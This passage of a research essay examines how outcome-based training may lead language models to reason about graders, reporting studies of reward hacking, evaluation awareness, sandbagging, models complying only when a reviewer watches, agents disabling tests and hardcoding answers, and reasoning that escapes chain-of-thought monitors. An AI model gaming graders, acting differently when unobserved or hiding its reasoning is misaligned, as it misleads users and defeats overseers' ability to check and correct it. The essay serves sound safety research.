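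A forum commenter gave a related explanation, which is that when a rubric is complex and the prompt looks like real use, a model can't easily guess what the grader will reward, so its best chance of a high score may be to do what the user would want. In the formula for the value of knowing the scoring rule, this is the case where one answer is close to best under almost every plausible rule. A model with a general tendency to serve graders could therefore still be helpful in everyday use, and the critic's experience would not be evidence against that tendency.

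The critic conceded many of these points or had never denied them. The essay cites the contrastive experiment, and the critic had already accepted that models adapt to their graders. The critic also found it plausible that many users see frequent reward hacking, and agreed that judging models are part of the training in question. The critic still claimed that flexible pursuit depends on context and is weaker in deployment. Schoen called this claim far weaker and more reasonable than the impression the essay gave. The exchange ended without agreement on an experiment.

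They still disagree about misbehaviour in everyday coding, such as when a model oversells unfinished work and continues after the user objects. The critic sees this persistence as a sign of a reflex. But the model might be trying to satisfy the graders used in training, and a user's complaint gives it no information about what they reward. The critic had already answered a version of this point, arguing that a judge that scored user satisfaction would take a user's annoyance into account, so a model that understood the judge well would change its behaviour. Whether this answer works depends on what the companies' judges check, which outsiders don't know. Contrastive finetuning could settle the question for a particular habit. If a model stopped overselling its work once it believed that graders penalise this, that would show the overselling was more than a reflex.

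Two other comments complicate the critic's account. One pointed out that training episodes are usually long and unsupervised, while most everyday use involves short exchanges in which a person keeps checking the work. A user who reports a lot of misbehaviour runs agents on very difficult tasks for long periods. The lack of supervision or the difficulty of the task, rather than the appearance of grading, might therefore trigger the pursuit of reward. Another commenter doubted that reflex and pursuit can be clearly separated, because more varied training could make a reflex depend on more and more features of the situation until it was hard to tell from a plan.

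### A Claude model trained on real reward hacks

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an experiment relevant to both sides of this dispute. Anthropic took a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in its reinforcement learning and trained it on a large and varied set of reward hacks that had occurred in real training environments. If a model learns only separate tricks from reward hacks, this training should simply have given it more of them.

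Instead, the model seemed to take whatever actions it believed would earn a high reward in the current episode, even when these were harmful, deceptive or clearly against the wishes of the user or developer. It also showed much more awareness of graders and evaluations. But when nothing in the context suggested reward or grading, or when the rewarded action was also the right one, it appeared aligned.

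The researchers saw no sign of emergent misalignment. The model did not seem to care about reward beyond the current episode, or to have developed the wider aims that Redwood Research groups under fitness-seeking. When they used it to monitor for reward hacking, it did not cover for copies of itself. It also seemed unaware of its own tendency to hack, so developers can't rely on asking a model whether it tends to hack.

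The experiment supports Generality, because practice on many particular hacks produced a flexible aim. It also supports the critic's view that the aim depends on context. The evidence for both is limited. Anthropic chose to train the model on hacks, whereas detected successful hacks were rare in the training of o3 and Mythos 5.1, so ordinary training may produce a much weaker tendency or none. The model's evaluation awareness was also so high that it may have recognised some of the tests in which it appeared aligned, even if they never mentioned a grade.

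If flexible pursuit does depend on signs of grading, the way customers set up their work partly determines how far it carries over into real use. Many now run coding agents in a loop against a test suite or a numerical target, which closely resembles a training episode. One forum commenter described telling agents to keep going until a few hundred tests passed. Hours later the agents reported success, but they had disabled 15 tests as impossible and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the code.

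## How much comes from outcome training and how much from pretraining

Every language model discussed so far was pretrained on text about AI training before it underwent reinforcement learning. A sceptic can therefore accept the results on o3 and Claude but doubt that outcome-based training contributed much to them. If models mostly learn about tests and graders in pretraining, a model fresh from pretraining should already be able to tell tests from real use. Larger models should do this better, because they learn more in pretraining, and outcome-based training should hardly change how aware a model is.

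### What a model has before any reward

OLMo 3's developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, so researchers can check the Knowledge premise on models that have only been pretrained. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* covers two of these base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers built a linear probe for each layer from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, one as if for a real user and the other as if for an AI evaluator. At some layers of both base models, the probe also separated real ChatGPT conversations from benchmark questions.

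Pretraining alone therefore gives a model some internal marker of what a test looks like. To predict text well, a model has to distinguish between kinds of text, and an exam question reads differently from a stranger's request for help with a letter. Registering that difference falls short of situational awareness, because a model could do it without any knowledge of how developers grade models and without connecting the difference to itself. The benchmark questions also differed from the conversations in topic, style and length, and building the probe from matched pairs only partly corrects for this.

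### Whether larger models are better at spotting tests

In 2024, Laine and colleagues introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, part of which measures whether a model can distinguish test prompts from real ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found evidence that the leading models of the time could tell records of evaluations from records of ordinary use. When Li and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, the newest model in each commercial family did best. But a newer model usually differs from its predecessor in size, pretraining text and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these results which difference caused the improvement.

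Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tried to isolate size. They studied Google's Gemma 3 models, from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters, two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They built a probe for every layer of each model from 203 short contrasting prompts, then applied the probes to 400 prompts from Laine and colleagues' dataset. If $A$ is a probe's result on the scale that Li and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5, a model's score is how far its best layer gets from that. They report that the score follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

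$$|A-0.5| \approx a\,N^{b}$$

Their text gives no values for $a$ and $b$ and no measure of fit, so a reader can't use the law to make the hoped-for forecasts. The law can't hold indefinitely anyway, because its left side never exceeds 0.5. Picking the best layer also favours large models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck.

The selection of models is a further weakness. Chaudhary and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis because the Qwen scores did not grow with size and peaked at unusual depths, which they thought might come from exposure to benchmark data. They may be right, but a law that holds across families only after an exception is removed is less impressive than one that holds across all of them. They also count 15 models but list only ten in the four remaining families. Size is not the only thing that affects the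 score, since changing the template that wraps each prompt lowered it substantially for gpt-oss-20b.

The main limit on the sceptic's argument is that all of these models were instruction-tuned, or trained to act as assistants rather than just predict text, so a trend among them can't show what pretraining does alone. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without this tuning and found that it mattered more than size. Tuning raised detection scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised them by only about 0.07. At that rate, a model would need about 270 times as many parameters to match the gain that one 9-billion-parameter Gemma model got from tuning.

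Even so, this result isn't evidence for outcome training in particular, because instruction tuning usually starts by having the model imitate example answers and may then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is outcome-based. Nayan and colleagues also found that switching on a Qwen3 model's "thinking" mode changed its score by less than 0.015. That comparison uses the same trained model twice, so it suggests that extra reasoning while answering doesn't help much with detection. It doesn't show how the reinforcement learning behind that reasoning had already affected the model.

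### Following one model through its training

OLMo's checkpoints allow a more direct comparison. After pretraining, its developers fine-tune the model on example answers. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses ready-made pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Reinforcement learning comes last and produces the reasoning model, Think. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), this last stage uses about 105,000 prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model, with rewards that a program can verify.

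The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* got much better at separating tests from real use after the model was fine-tuned on examples, and then stayed about as good. The probe's direction followed the same pattern. Its cosine similarity between the base model and later stages was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one, but at least 0.998 between any two later stages. On this measure, outcome training added almost nothing to how the model represents the difference between tests and real use.

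The researchers also gave each checkpoint 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, sampled three answers to each, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer showed any awareness of being tested. The table gives the share of answers in which the judge found at least a weak sign of such awareness.

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 3.7% | 3.4% |
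| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, the rate rose by more than half during reinforcement learning, from about 115 answers to 183. The smaller model's increase, from 75 to 97, could be chance. The judge rated nearly all of these signs weak or ambiguous. Clearer statements made up only 0.13% of the larger model's answers at the end, fewer than in its base version. The base models also answered directly, without any reasoning in which to comment on the prompt, which may explain part of the early jump.

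*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison within the same family. OLMo 3.1 32B Think has the same base model, examples, preference data and reinforcement learning data as the earlier 32B Think model. The only difference is about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The rate at which the model mentions being tested roughly doubled over those weeks. Model size and pretraining can't explain the increase, because both stayed the same.

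The comparison doesn't include a model trained for the same three weeks on meaningless rewards, so longer training of any kind might have had this effect. Bharadwaj and Kirk also say it is unclear whether the finding extends to frontier models, whose training is quite different. Not every training stage increases mentions of tests. A reader commented on the post that the released DPO checkpoint mentions tests less than its predecessor, and disputed the post's explanation. The reader argued that DPO should respond to whether preferred answers mention tests more than rejected ones do, not to how often the data mentions tests overall.

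The results on representation and on stated awareness are consistent if reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model mentions a distinction it could already draw. Schoen and Nitishinskaya interpret the o3 run the same way, because propensity seemed to change and capability did not. If so, the sceptic is largely right about capability but wrong, at least for the larger OLMo model, about what models do unprompted.

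### More exploitation with little talk of tests

A model can exploit its grader more often without talking more about tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings and counted how often models took an unintended action that scored well. In one setting, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and a simple program checks only that every file has a summary in the right format. The model games the task if it invents a summary for the empty file. In another, a customer-service assistant should send every customer a link for rating it, and games the task by sending the link less often to rude customers.

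The researchers tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was a further-trained version of the first, and it exploited its tasks more often.

| Before | After | Relative rise in exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B, fine-tuned on reasoning examples | OLMo 3 32B Think | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 56% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 | between 56% and 170% |
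| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | between 56% and 170% |

These figures are relative, so a rise from 10% of attempts to 13.2% would also count as 32%. Exploitation increased in all but one setting, by 43% on average in tasks without coding and by 301%, or about fourfold, in tasks with coding. All four trained models had practised on mathematics and code, so the pattern is consistent with either habits learned in training or a broader tendency that is strongest in familiar kinds of task.

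Part of the increase arose because some of the earlier models got stuck in the more complicated settings and never reached the point where they could cheat. The OLMo pair also differs in DPO, not just reinforcement learning. But cheating takes almost no skill in the two multiple-choice settings. In one of them, the model is told that a particular wrong answer will score best.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues attribute the small increase in the OLMo pair to the "before" model having learned by imitating reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which had both already been through reinforcement learning. If those models wrote about tests and scoring, OLMo could have learned to do the same during fine-tuning without being rewarded for it. The jump at the fine-tuning stage in the table of OLMo checkpoints may therefore be partly an indirect effect of outcome training on other models.

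Longer reasoning affected exploitation much less than training did. All six models exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low (16,000 versus 2,480 tokens for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning at all. If exploitation always required careful thought about the grader, more reasoning should have increased it more consistently. Some exploitation is probably habit, which reasoning can also override.

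Frontier models in the same settings very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. This is a lower bound, since most of the companies that make them show only summaries of their models' reasoning, or none of it. The researchers don't report this measure for the four pairs, but they noticed that the trained models in the pairs more often mentioned facts that matter for scoring, such as that an invented summary would pass the check. They couldn't tell whether these models thought about such facts more or only wrote them down more.

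A model that reads the checking program and sees that only format counts knows how to score well, whether or not it believes the job is real. A monitor that searches only for suspicion of being tested would miss this knowledge. Stated interest in the grader can also be a poor guide. Højmark and colleagues found no clear rise in it between the early and late o3 checkpoints, although their experiment with planted beliefs showed a clear rise in reward-seeking.

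### An experiment with monitored training

In the before-and-after pairs, the starting model is as the developers made it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) varied the starting model and kept the reward the same. They tested whether ordinary outcome training could make a model behave differently when nobody is watching, even though the reward never favours this and no example shows it.

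The researchers first built a model organism, which is a model deliberately given certain traits so that they can be studied. They trained the released version of Kimi K2.6 on about 11,000 invented documents, and then on several hundred example episodes, to give it three traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce. These were valuing the total help it gives to everyone over time, following rules for the sake of their consequences, and acting on realistic probabilities rather than the worst case. None of the documents mentioned monitoring. A separate set of 100 episodes taught the model to read a file that records whether a reviewer is present. In 40 matched pairs of these episodes, the file's contents differed but the model's actions were identical, so the pairs did not link being watched to behaving differently.

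The model then underwent reinforcement learning in three settings. Each had a company policy that required the model to serve some users badly, and a document warning that a reviewer who found the model departing from the policy might take it out of service. The reward depended on following the policy and doing the task well. Every training episode included a reviewer.

This last detail decides what the reward can teach. Compare a model that always complies with one that complies only when watched. Let $\mu$ be the share of graded episodes in which the model believes nobody is watching, $r_c$ the reward for complying and $r_d$ the reward for departing from the policy. The model that always complies earns more by

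$$\mu\,(r_c - r_d)$$

on average. In the sales setting, complying earns 1 and departing earns 0, so the difference is simply $\mu$. When every graded episode is monitored, $\mu$ is zero and the two models earn exactly the same. The optimiser has no unwatched episode to learn from, so unwatched behaviour can change only as a side effect of updates on watched ones. Whether compliance spreads to unwatched episodes then depends on why the model complies in the first place.

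The researchers measured the gap, in percentage points, between compliance with and without a reviewer. They compared the model organism with a control that had only the 100 episodes about the monitoring file. The results after reinforcement learning come from four runs in each setting.

| Setting and policy | Organism before | Organism after (average) | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
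| Sales: push the paid plan on everyone, though the free one fits | 10 | 95 | 35 | 6 to 39 |
| Sandbag: hand biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model | 18 | 43 | 0 | No gap |
| Typecheck: skip a code check for users who don't pay | 1 | 61 | 2 | No gap |

The organism's written reasoning changed along with its behaviour. Between 2% and 26% of its monitored episodes, depending on the setting, contained reasoning about the consequences of oversight before reinforcement learning, and 92% to 100% did afterwards. In a typical passage from before this training, the organism weighs the harm of overcharging one non-profit organisation against the harm to future visitors if the company withdrew the assistant. The way such a model behaves under review doesn't show how it behaves otherwise, even though it isn't hostile to anyone.

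### Why the control matters

The control had the same tasks, reward and file to read as the organism, so it should also have learned to act on whether anyone is watching if outcome-based training were enough. It did show a gap in the sales setting, but its motive looked different. Before reinforcement learning, the control complied under review mostly because the policy required it, and a model with that motive has no reason to stop when the reviewer leaves. Its average gap across the four runs then fell from 35 to 22 points, while the organism's rose to 95. In one of the two control runs with a large gap, the gap dropped from 31 to 9 points with further training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from how the organism was prepared, and not from reinforcement learning alone.

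That conclusion is probably right, but the two settings where the control showed no gap support it less than they seem to. In the sandbag setting, the control complied 95.8% of the time with or without a reviewer before reinforcement learning began, so training could raise its compliance very little. In the typecheck setting, it rarely opened the monitoring file and still hardly ever followed the policy in later tests, so it could hardly comply selectively. Only the sales setting gave the control a real opportunity to show a gap. The control had also received far less fine-tuning than the organism, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the traits' content from the effect of additional training.

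The starting model mattered in the replications too, all of which used the sales setting. With Qwen3.8-27B, a small gap grew to between 96 and 100 points in three of four runs. The researchers examined the model's motives in two runs, and in one of them it mostly complied because of the policy. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B had a gap of 31 points before training and 25 after. The effect didn't appear in Nvidia's Nemotron models. Two of them seldom read the monitoring file, a third often complied even when unwatched, and the largest followed the policy for its own sake and ended with only a small gap. The researchers had tuned the recipe for Kimi, so these failures don't prove that the other models are immune.

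The gap did not always last. In the sandbag setting, it had disappeared or nearly disappeared in three of four runs by the last measurement, because compliance eventually spread to unwatched episodes. In the sales setting, it stayed above 80 points in every run. The learned behaviour transferred between the three settings, with average gaps of 42 to 92 points in settings the model hadn't trained on, but these settings are variations on one conflict. On an outside test in which an agent reads a recommendation to replace it, the model organism misreported the recommendation in 13% of attempts before reinforcement learning and in about 5% to 11% after.

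The experiment also measured evaluation awareness at each stage of training. After each episode, the researchers asked the model five questions about whether it had been in a test. The released Kimi model called almost every episode a test. After training on the invented documents and examples, the average score in monitored episodes fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, perhaps because the documents described a world where such files are ordinary. Reinforcement learning raised it again, to between 0.63 and 0.70, yet the trained models almost never mentioned a test in their own reasoning. Outcome training here increased the awareness that models reported when asked but barely changed how often they mentioned a test unprompted, which is the opposite of the pattern in o3. The absolute scores mean little, because the models sometimes cited the question itself as a sign of a test.

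### Causes that multiply

It may be impossible to say what percentage of a model's awareness comes from each stage of training, because the contributions multiply. Suppose a model mentions graders in 1% of its attempts after pretraining, and reinforcement learning raises this to 20%. The figure would have stayed at 1% without reinforcement learning, but without the pretraining text there might have been nothing to reinforce, and it would have stayed near zero. Nearly all of the 20% could therefore be attributed to either stage.

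The natural-schemers experiment shows this interaction most clearly, since the same reward widened the gap in one starting model and not in the other. The demand-characteristics account holds that models guess what a test is for because their pretraining text makes the guess likely, so it also predicts that the reward's effect depends on the starting model. Geodesic Research's toy model predicts this too, since small differences at the start determine which of two equally rewarded strategies wins. An outcome-based reward can therefore be harmless on one starting model and strongly amplify existing tendencies in another, and a developer can't tell which will happen from the reward alone.

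OLMo models could be used to test how far the amplification goes when a model hasn't been trained on other models' reasoning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes six models with 7 billion parameters that were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without first being fine-tuned on examples. They trained on mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture, and two of them trained for more steps than the rest. If these models mention graders more often than the base model does, and the two longer-trained ones do so most often, imitation of other reasoning models during fine-tuning can't be the cause. Training more copies of the base model on the same prompts with random rewards would then show whether the reward caused the increase.

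## Changes to training that weaken the pressure

Developers can reduce a model's reasoning about graders through their choice of reward, prompts, graders or later training. The claim that situational awareness appears "whether or not developers intend it" can mean that it appears without anyone aiming for it, or that it also survives attempts to prevent it. The o3 record supports the first meaning, since OpenAI had no evident reason to want a model that searches for grading files. The second is the Resilience premise, and the evidence for it varies by countermeasure.

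### Matching the grader to the task

If a grader rewards exactly what the prompt asks for, the Payoff premise is false, because the model gains nothing by guessing how its work will be scored. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended steps in this direction in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company wants developers to use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up training data, and to adjust graders so that models lose reward for exploiting their environment.

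Some mismatches may be simple mistakes. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a late checkpoint that sometimes searched for grader files before looking at the task. The speaker guessed, but did not know, that some training environments had accidentally contained such files and that the model had earned reward by finding them. If so, deleting the files would remove one strong incentive to look for graders. The model would still benefit from considering which of several fixes for a bug would pass the hidden tests.

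Better graders also may not remove much of the reward for this reasoning. Detected hacks were very rare in o3's training while metagaming grew, so most of that reward may have come from work that a good grader should also reward. Better graders would also still reward any hacks they missed. Even an accurate reward doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues used a reward with no errors, yet their model organism learned to comply mainly when watched.

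### Stating the criteria in the prompt

Developers can also state the grading criteria in the prompt, which attacks Payoff even when the grader is imperfect. In the invented coding example, a hint that was right 80% of the time raised the average reward by 0.088. Suppose the prompt names the grader in a share $s$ of such tasks, and thinking about graders costs 0.02 on every task. A model that always thinks about graders then changes its average reward by

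$$0.088(1-s) - 0.02$$

This is negative once $s$ exceeds about 77%. But a model that speculates only when the prompt doesn't name the grader would still benefit, so partial disclosure might make speculation more selective without ending it.

Disclosure can also lower the measured rate of metagaming without changing how a model thinks, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya's definition excludes reading the criteria in a prompt and working to satisfy them. A model that does this may still be learning to put scoring rules above its instructions, as the late o3 checkpoint did in the toy environment. Disclosure is therefore safest when the criteria and the instructions agree. The model must also believe what it reads, and the same checkpoint sometimes dismissed a warning about human review as a bluff.

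Some evidence suggests that clear limits help when a model is in use. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, would attack targets outside its assignment in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, this behaviour fell substantially when the testers said that anything not listed was out of scope. But Astra had often recognised the original limits in its reasoning and gone beyond them anyway, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the behaviour. The test also concerned the limits of a task, not its grading. Researchers could test the effect of disclosing grading criteria during training by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same graders and stating the criteria to only one.

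### Making training look like real use

Realistic environments weaken Payoff in another way, by removing the hints that let a model guess its grader. In the coding example, a hint had to be right more than about 61% of the time to be worth following. If training looks like real use, the good behaviour it rewards should be more likely to carry over to real use, but so should any remaining habit of thinking about graders. Variety has a similar drawback, since having more environments favours reasoning about the grader in Meinke's toy model.

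Prompts that looked more like deployment reduced Mythos 5's grader awareness only modestly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a more encouraging result. OpenAI researchers mixed a small share of realistic conversations, on subjects such as law and education, into a model's usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception and reward hacking. Training on health data alone also improved results outside health.

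Good behaviour can therefore spread beyond the tasks used to train it. But the benchmark scores don't show why the model behaved better. It may have come to value honesty, or learned that graders of such conversations like honesty and applied that lesson to the benchmarks.

Every graded episode in the natural-schemers experiment included a reviewer, so it might help to add graded episodes in which the model believes nobody is watching. If these made up 10% of graded episodes, always complying would earn 0.1 more reward on average in the sales setting than complying only under review, and training would favour consistency. However, the episodes would have to convince the model. If it suspected a hidden grader in every private session, it would behave as if watched, and the difference in reward would stay near zero.

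### Labelling a behaviour as part of the exercise

Inoculation prompting aims to reduce Generality and leaves Payoff unchanged. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. For example, if the training data contains code that passes only the visible test, the added instruction asks for code that works on that test and fails on everything else. Wichers and colleagues (2025) hypothesised in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model trained this way wouldn't learn to misbehave when nobody asks it to.

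This is plausible because each update changes how likely a token is after a particular text, and that text now includes the request. A model that already follows such requests also needs to change less to produce the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues therefore suggested trying several prompts on the model and choosing the one that elicits the behaviour most reliably, which they expected to give the strongest protection.

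In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a single system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning on examples. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model generates its own attempts, and asking for hacks may lead it to discover more of them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews the later work. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But Wong and colleagues found that it gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

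It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the prompt's specific instruction. Riché and Warncke attribute part of it to training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content, and then leaving that prompt out when the model is used. Other researchers have tried to improve the method by adding clean examples, or by including in the request a password that developers can later block. O'Brien and colleagues used a special token to quarantine unwanted material, but nearby cues in the text can reactivate that material.

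Reactivation would be a serious problem for grader reasoning, because much real coding work looks like a training exercise. A model that has learned to exploit graders when its prompt describes an exercise might do the same when a customer gives it a test suite and a target score. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues cite inoculation prompting and work by Xiao and Phuong (2026) as evidence that when training ties a behaviour to a cue, models learn to make the behaviour conditional on that cue. They see a similar mechanism behind their own model organism's dependence on reviewers. Inoculation therefore relies on the kind of context-dependence that worries safety researchers, and it protects users only while nothing in real use resembles the cue. Developers also can't request a behaviour they haven't noticed or anticipated.

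### What alignment training did to o3

Alignment training after capabilities training is the most direct test of Resilience. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late capabilities checkpoint of o3 with the released model, which had also gone through OpenAI's safety and alignment training. The table shows the share of attempts in which their monitor found metagaming.

| Test | Late capabilities checkpoint | Released o3 |
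|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Alignment training hardly changed the rate in the coding test. In the sandbagging test, metagaming more than doubled, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of attempts. The threat to its deployment or its abilities seemed to at least partly motivate the released model, even when the researchers varied the scenario in many ways. These two results support Resilience, at least against the alignment training that OpenAI used at the time.

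Falsification also fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in the log test, which looks like a success. The model may have learned to value accurate records, in which case it had no reason to consider what a grader might want. Or it may have learned that graders punish falsified logs, and stopped writing about graders while still taking them into account. Either change would produce honest logs and a chain of thought that doesn't mention graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which had happened and were working on a way to find out.

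A less worrying possibility is that the late checkpoint talked about graders partly to excuse a deception it was already inclined to commit. An honest model would then have nothing to excuse. The high rate in the coding test also makes it unlikely that alignment training taught o3 to avoid mentioning graders everywhere, though it could still have taught the model to avoid the subject in scenarios that resemble alignment training. Planting opposite beliefs about graders in copies of the released o3 would help show whether it was still trying to satisfy a grader, because only then should its honesty on the log test depend on those beliefs.

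The 2025 study went further and trained the released o3 and o4-mini against scheming. The researchers gave a model anti-scheming principles in its prompt, kept the attempts with both good actions and good reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on them with the principles removed from the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning that scored only actions. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions such as lying or withholding information fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, across tests that differed widely from the training tasks.

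Both models also stated explicitly more often that a scenario was a test of alignment or honesty, doing so in about 5% of attempts, about double o3's earlier rate. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that removing such statements from the chain of thought increased covert actions and inserting them reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement therefore depended on the models' suspicion that they were being tested. According to the talk on the study, this suspicion very probably can't explain all of the improvement, which seems right given that covert actions fell about thirtyfold. But when the researchers gave a safety-trained model more training for performance alone, covert actions increased again and the model referred to its principles less often.

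### How often it happens in real use

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for metagaming outside tests. In a sample of recent internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a monitor flagged and human reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment.

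The two figures come from different models, and one is a share of conversations while the other is a share of turns, so they don't show that metagaming is three times as common in ChatGPT. If 0.03% of turns contain metagaming, up to about 0.3% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one case. Both figures also leave out any metagaming that the monitor missed or the model didn't write down.

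The rates are far below those in the alignment tests, so a strong form of the carry-over claim, that models constantly talk about graders wherever they work, is false for this traffic. Rare cases could still matter where the stakes are high. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data, infers that the company is less likely to log its actions, and misbehaves because it thinks nobody will check.

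### Why a penalty may only hide the reasoning

Developers could penalise any chain of thought that mentions graders. This would weaken Selection for the written reasoning but would not change the reward for the guess itself. In the coding example, a model that follows the hint gets an average reward of 0.868, and one that ignores graders gets 0.78. If developers subtract 0.2 whenever a monitor finds talk of graders, a model that writes down its guess gets 0.668, so it would do better to stop guessing. But a model that makes the same guess without writing it down still gets 0.868.

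Training can produce this silent policy even if the model never decides to hide anything. Attempts vary in wording, and the ones that happen to escape the monitor score higher. A model might use unfamiliar words for its graders, as o3 did without any such penalty, or not mention them at all. Penalising activations that a probe associates with graders has the same weakness, because the model may learn to represent graders in a form the probe doesn't detect.

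How likely this is depends on what a model can do without writing it down. Mythos 5 already represented graders in many episodes where its text didn't mention them. Researchers have also measured how well models can alter their chain of thought on request, such as by avoiding a certain word. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models tested by March 2026 succeeded less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cut this ability more than tenfold. Later results were less reassuring. Financial Express reports that on a test with medium-length reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra's rate was 60.9%. OpenAI also found successful simulated attacks in which Astra, at its highest reasoning settings, wrote no chain of thought.

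In its September guidelines, OpenAI therefore says that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought during training. It had already broken this rule by accident. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that the mistake had not made its models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the analysis. So limited exposure may do little damage, but neither organization treats this as a reason to grade reasoning on purpose.

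Keeping a model's reasoning from graders removes the direct incentive to disguise it, but some pressure remains. In anti-scheming training, for instance, the fine-tuning examples were chosen partly for good reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a slower process, in which developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests and then work to improve the scores. That process would miss misbehaviour that occurs only when a model correctly expects no monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking further progress when the rate crosses a threshold. If developers respond by adjusting the training until the measured rate falls, they may again favour models that recognise tests silently.

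In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now checks during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed an agreement in November 2026 that lets a team from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. The team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it, and will publish its conclusions.

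### Rewarding attention to the user

All of these measures would be easier to judge if developers could reward a model for understanding its task and user without also rewarding it for guessing its grader. In principle, they could do this by assigning graders at random, so that the prompt contains no useful hint about which one will apply. In the coding example, following a hint that is right half the time would earn 0.73, less than the 0.78 from ignoring it. Using information about the user would still increase the reward, provided that every grader takes it into account. For example, an answer to a beginner would earn more with an explanation, whichever grader scored it.

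The reversed sandbagging test is also encouraging, because training didn't increase o3's talk of being evaluated when the best answer was clear. Developers may therefore be able to discourage much of this speculation by making the right answer clear, without making the model worse at understanding what people want.

One argument against these changes is that real requests are incomplete, so a good assistant has to infer what the person would accept. In training, the grader determines what counts as acceptable. A model that considers an edge case because a hidden test might check it writes the same code as one that considers it because a user might run into it, and both get the same reward. If developers removed everything that needs guessing, they would also remove the practice that makes models useful on vague requests. Another argument is that no grader matches a user's interests in every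 case, so a more capable model may find differences that its developers have overlooked.

The objection is correct that when graders and users want the same thing, reward can't separate thinking about the grader from thinking about the user, but in those cases the difference does little immediate harm. Developers can do more about the cases where graders and users disagree, by finding them and giving more reward to responses that serve the user. To test whether this worked, they could plant opposite beliefs about what graders and users want in copies of the model from before and after the change. The grader's influence on the model's responses should shrink, and the model should remain as good at working out what users want.
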